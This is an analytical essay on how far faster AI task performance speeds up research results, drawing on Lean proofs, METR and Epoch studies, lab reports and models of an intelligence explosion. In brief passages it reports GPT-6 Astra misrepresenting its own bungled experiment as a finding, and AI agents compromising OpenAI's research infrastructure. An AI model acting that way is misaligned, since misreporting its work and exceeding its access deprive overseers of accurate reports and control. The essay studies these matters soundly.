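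The following month, the company Axiom Math finished a larger project on the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. The proof that the known list of these groups is complete runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the result was 43.1 million lines of Lean.

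Nobody has timed a human team on either job, so the ratio of speeds hasn't been measured. The amount of text alone makes it very unlikely that people could have worked as fast. At 1,000 lines every working day, one person would need about 170 years to write Axiom's proof, and a hundred people would need most of two years, although human-written Lean might well be more compact.

Page counts are a poor measure of the work involved. The agents wrote about 100,000 lines for each page of the Fermat proof but only about 2,900 for each page of the classification, presumably because the Fermat proof's 129 pages depend on a great deal of earlier mathematics that the agents also had to put into Lean.

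The project still took a lot of human work. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors. If all 31 worked full time on each of the 24 days, that would be about three working years of labour, not counting preparation. They also gave the agents an initial blueprint of the statements to prove. One published argument turned out to have a problem, and the final proof avoids it by using a different argument.

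Writing speed probably didn't limit the agents. Axiom's 43.1 million lines come to about 21 per second. If a line averages 12 tokens, three or four copies writing nonstop at the standard speed of 75 tokens per second could have produced the finished text. Axiom used dozens of agents, so most of their time must have gone into reasoning, failed attempts, and waiting for Lean or for one another.

This work suits parallel agents unusually well. Once somebody has stated the intermediate results exactly, one agent can prove the fiftieth while another is still working on the tenth. Lean checks each proof automatically, so errors show up quickly and nobody has to read millions of lines to confirm the result.

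### A research group's own work

Epoch AI got much less impressive results when it tested the leading models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

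In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the best average score, at 65%. Hong and colleagues would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, for instance, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

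A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two newest. None met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general index of ability. But two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre.

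These tasks all come from one organisation with demanding standards. The test is also harder than it might appear, because Epoch removes tasks that models can do. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step.

Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters for speed as well as quality, because a model that can't recognise a better answer can't be trusted to check its own. Lean does this checking in mathematics, but at Epoch a researcher has to do it.

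### How failure uses up the speed

Suppose an employer has an AI system try a task once, has a person check the result, and gives the task to that person if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*

where *a* is the time for the AI's attempt, *c* is the time to check it, *p* is the chance that it succeeds, and *h* is the time the person needs to do the task. The attempt and the check happen every time, but the person's own work is necessary only when the AI fails.

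Suppose a task takes a person four hours. An AI attempts it in 12 minutes (0.2 hours), checking takes half an hour, and a person does the task if the attempt fails, which happens half the time. The expected time is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.7 hours, so the work gets done only about 1.5 times faster, even though the AI's attempt is 20 times faster than a person.

The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

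| Change | Expected hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| The attempt takes no time at all | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Checking takes 6 minutes | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 90% of attempts succeed | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 90% succeed and checking takes 6 minutes | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| 10% of attempts succeed | 4.3 | 0.9 |

Making the model more reliable would save far more time here than making it infinitely fast, which would barely help. Trying the AI first saves time only if *p* is greater than (*a* + *c*) ÷ *h*, which is 17.5% in this example.

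Patwardhan and colleagues applied the same formula to GDPval. For the time needed to check a piece of work, they used the time experts took to grade it, which averaged 109 minutes. They counted an attempt as a success only if the experts preferred it to the professional's work.

| Model | Success rate | Speed-up, attempt alone | Tried once, then done by a person | Retried until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
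| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The fastest model made the work slower. GPT-5's speed advantage shrank from 90-fold to 12%, and its cost advantage shrank from 474-fold to 1.18-fold. If GPT-5 had written ten times faster, the expected time would have fallen by only about four minutes out of 360.

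These figures probably underestimate the models, because work can be usable without being better than an expert's. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing entries, they rated only about 29% of them bad or worse, and the most common rating was acceptable but not as good. If only the entries rated bad or worse needed redoing, the success rate would be about 82% and the speed-up about 2.2-fold. The graders' 109 minutes may also be longer than an ordinary check would take, since they were comparing at least two pieces of work. The calculation also leaves out checking the professional's work, which a careful firm would do too.

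Even a model that worked instantly and always succeeded couldn't have gained much more, though. Checking took 109 minutes for each 404 minutes of human work, which limits the speed-up to 3.7 times. To exceed that limit, people would have to check faster, check only a sample, or stop checking.

Retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent, because a model that fails a task tends to fail it again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the four-hour task would take (*a* + *c*) ÷ *p*, or 1.4 hours, on average. But suppose a model behaves as GPT-5 did near its time horizon, so that it always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. After one failure, a second attempt has only a one in six chance of working. It saves an average of 40 minutes of human work but takes 42 minutes to make and check, so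 the employer might as well stop after the first attempt.

A person can often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again. If repairs to the four-hour task took an hour and a half, the expected time would be 1.45 hours and the speed-up 2.8-fold. But repairs can take longer than doing the job by hand, as Wang and colleagues found with some of their freelancers. According to the METR note, a better model may need help half as often, but the remaining problems are likely to be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

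The formula also assumes that the check catches every mistake. The experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries in GDPval to be catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as an incorrect diagnosis. If a hurried reviewer misses one of these, the formula counts it as time saved.

Machine time and human time count differently for the employer. Someone who does other work during the AI's 12 minutes spends 2.5 hours on the task instead of 2.7, and an agent that runs overnight takes up none of that person's working time. This lets the person complete more tasks, but each task takes just as long from start to finish.

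When a machine does the checking and nobody has to step in after a failure, the expected time is roughly the time per attempt divided by the chance of success, or *a* ÷ *p*. An agent that needs 12 minutes per attempt and fails nine times out of ten would finish a proof in about two hours on average, half the time of a person who needs four hours. Ten agents working at once could finish sooner. If a person had to spend half an hour checking each attempt, the single agent's average would rise to seven hours.

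## Whether faster tasks bring faster results

Drexler's claim is about how fast machines perform tasks. It doesn't follow that results such as a finished product or an approved drug will arrive sooner by the same factor. Readers often infer this, but Drexler doesn't say it.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days of that work 50 times faster. That part now takes 1.6 days. The other 20 days don't change, so the project takes 21.6 days, which is only 4.6 times faster. This is Amdahl's law again, with the tasks AI doesn't speed up in place of the sequential work and the AI's speed in place of the number of copies.

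Even if the 80 days of tasks took no time, the project would still take the other 20 days, so speeding up those tasks could make it at most five times faster.

| Share of the project that speeds up | Those tasks 10 times faster | 50 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

In the 80% example, the slow part's share of the project time grows from 20% to 93%. Making the AI another ten times faster would then save about a day and a half, while halving the time the slow part takes would save ten days.

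Amdahl's law assumes that the parts happen one after another, but in real projects some overlap. If a builder needs a permit that takes 30 days and drawings that take 20, and works on both at once, instant drawings wouldn't let construction start any sooner.

### What stays slow

Someone who can review 20 code changes a day can keep up with a team that writes 20. If AI agents raise the team's output to 160, either the backlog grows by 140 changes a day or the reviewer checks less carefully. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect this problem in AI research, because automated researchers can produce far more experiments, code and decisions in a given time. People who stop doing the work themselves may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. But AI systems leave much fuller records than people do, and other AI tools can help read them.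 Chan and colleagues don't claim to know which effect will be larger.

Some experiments take a fixed time however quickly someone designs them. Engineers usually judge the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it, and a trial that measures whether patients are healthier after a year takes a year plus the time to recruit them. Better simulations could make some of these tests unnecessary, but they can't shorten the ones that remain. AI research mostly avoids physical delays, but its experiments need scarce computing power, and a large training run can take months.

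Other people's decisions can also hold up a project. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Faster coding could have helped with the repairs, but people still had to decide when it was safe to resume. Delays are longer outside a single company. Chan and colleagues note that institutions already take years to work out a new technology's effects and respond to them, and that this may not speed up when AI research does.

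### Developers with and without AI

AI research is the best-measured test of how much faster tasks speed up results, and the early evidence was discouraging. In a 2025 trial, METR timed experienced software developers with and without the AI tools of early 2025. The tools slowed them down by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*.

That result is now out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that later models probably speed developers up. But in its fuller update on the trial, METR (2026) says the new data don't reliably show how large the effect is. More developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they may well be the ones who gain most from it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up. Some participants ran several agents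 at once, so METR couldn't reliably measure how long each task took.

A developer who runs four agents at once and reviews their work in turn might complete more tasks in a day without finishing any of them sooner. A trial that times single tasks can miss this gain in throughput.

People report larger gains when asked in surveys. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that people in earlier studies had overestimated their gains. The survey's figure for March 2025 seems to conflict with a trial that found a slowdown with tools from about the same time, although the two covered different people and measured different things.

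Code output has risen even more. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, worked out what the eightfold rise could mean for research. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time, and every line of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. So either coding took up far more than half of the job, or people changed how they worked once code became easier to produce. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before. That condition is demanding, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.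 A commenter on the note described a less impressive outcome, in which a team tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

### Two companies' accounts of their own research

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at list prices, about what an engineer on $75 an hour earns in eight hours. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used more than $7,000 worth a day.

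These figures measure what goes into the research. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not it produces anything useful. Over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown considerably. The company expects its overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures, because the tasks that agents can't do will take up more and more of its researchers' effort.

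In an interview published in November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credited recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But a major contribution from AI needn't mean a large speed-up. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a lab needs more research effort every year just to maintain its pace, and AI could supply much of that effort without raising the pace.

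### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations.

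Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

The 1.9 estimate could easily be wrong. Its 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that different assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate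 fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Unreleased models make a lasting change in the pace of AI progress look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace.

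METR was confident that faster growth in training computing didn't explain the acceleration. Its staff guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the rate of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

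In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect, saying on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but under Amdahl's law it is compatible with a much smaller overall speed-up. If about 44% of the research process became 12 times faster and the rest did not change, the overall speed-up would be 1.7-fold.

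Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help most in judging whether the speed-up can continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports only METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

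Anthropic's public account was also less informative than its private one. In August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the report and, as Brinsa recounts, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

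### How bottlenecks give way

Amdahl's law sets a fixed limit on a project's overall speedup only if the share of the work that AI cannot speed up stays the same. If people reorganise the project so that AI can speed up 95% of it instead of 80%, the limit rises from 5 times to 20 times.

Brinsa reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to leave some ideas untested because each took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more of them. At OpenAI, researchers used to wait for help from other teams when an experiment broke. Agents proved good at this troubleshooting, attendance at several teams' help sessions fell, and one team stopped holding them.

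Even computing can be redirected to other work. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments, and the computing allotted to models of that class fell by 59% within a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. The researchers kept using the chips, though presumably for work they had considered less urgent.

A team can also save time by running experiments in parallel instead of in sequence. If a design depends on three yes-or-no choices, and testing each choice takes a week-long training run, testing them one after another takes three weeks. Training all eight combinations at once takes one week but uses eight runs' worth of computing instead of three, so it makes sense only for a team with spare chips.

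Choosing better experiments avoids that cost. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every attempt, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on one H100 and 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt was the standard.

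If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multipliers of leading models had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months since then.

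Because the experiments ran one at a time, a higher multiplier means a shorter wait on the same hardware. If the 20 slow days in the 100-day project all went to experiments like these, a multiplier of 2.3 would cut them to 8.7. The project would then run 9.7 times as fast instead of 4.6 times.

Real research is messier than these problems, which each came with a fast, reliable score and needed no more than a single chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. The models were also worse than the best experts at recognising when a small improvement was noise. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration.

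The researchers examined 540 of the models' official submissions and found none with a truly new component. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the benchmark may have given nobody much reason to invent something.

*TasteVal* also sets the problem in advance, whereas researchers have to decide which problems are worth solving. Models seem weaker at making that choice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had models read the literature up to 2025 and propose new research, then compared their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched human researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Neither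 test shows that the models' choices would have led to worse results, because both use human judgement as the standard.

### Whether limited computing would stop a runaway speed-up

Some researchers expect more than a one-off gain. If AI systems could do all of AI research, they could improve AI software so that the same chips ran more or better AI researchers, which would then improve the software again. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this loop could speed up progress dramatically within months, even without new hardware.

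Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. For example, the first doubling of software efficiency might take six months and double the effective number of AI researchers. If the next doubling took one and a half times as much work, the doubled workforce would finish it in four and a half months, and the doubling after that would take less than three and a half. If the next doubling instead took three times as much work, it would need nine months, and progress would slow.

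Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, and finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. If so, the loop would accelerate. But the comparison measures research effort by the number of human researchers, who also had rapidly growing amounts of computing for their experiments.

The sceptics' case rests on that computing. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips could think of far more experiments than they could run. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing (*C*) and research labour (*L*) start out equally important, a standard formula for research output is

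output = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table gives the effect of having 100 times as much research labour with the same amount of computing.

| σ | Research output, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 (the limiting case of the formula) | 10 |
| 2 | 30 |

When σ is near 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips. At 0.5, the formula gives the same result as Amdahl's law for a project in which half the work becomes 100 times faster.

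*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, estimates σ from data on AI companies and gets opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model, computing and labour are strong substitutes, so a runaway speed-up looks possible. The alternative model accounts for the growing amounts of computing needed for experiments on the largest AI models, and its estimate of σ is about 0. Whitfill and Wu warn that the data on research computing and wages are limited.

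The disagreement is therefore largely about whether researchers need experiments at full scale. Those who expect a runaway speed-up can point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and that models are rapidly learning to choose experiments well. When Jaffe and Sherburn entered their results into an existing forecasting model, its estimated probability that better research judgement alone would set off a runaway speed-up rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement improves as quickly in large-scale research as it did on their single-chip problems. Sceptics can reply that a method that works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one, and that researchers can only find out by testing it in the large one.

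Economic models don't settle whether faster tasks bring faster results, because the answer depends on what each model includes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI labour can replace human labour in research, but explicitly leaves out whether a shortage of computing power for experiments or training could prevent a runaway speed-up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiments, training and running AI researchers as separate uses of computing power, any of which could become the bottleneck, as could human labour or data.

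Training time is another obstacle, because each new generation of AI researchers may need months of training. Forethought suggests that more efficient algorithms could shorten training runs as progress speeds up. If training efficiency doubles, a developer can produce an equally good model in 45 days instead of 90, or spend the full 90 days on a better one. A developer that kept shortening its runs would therefore have to give up some of the improvement that each new generation would otherwise bring.
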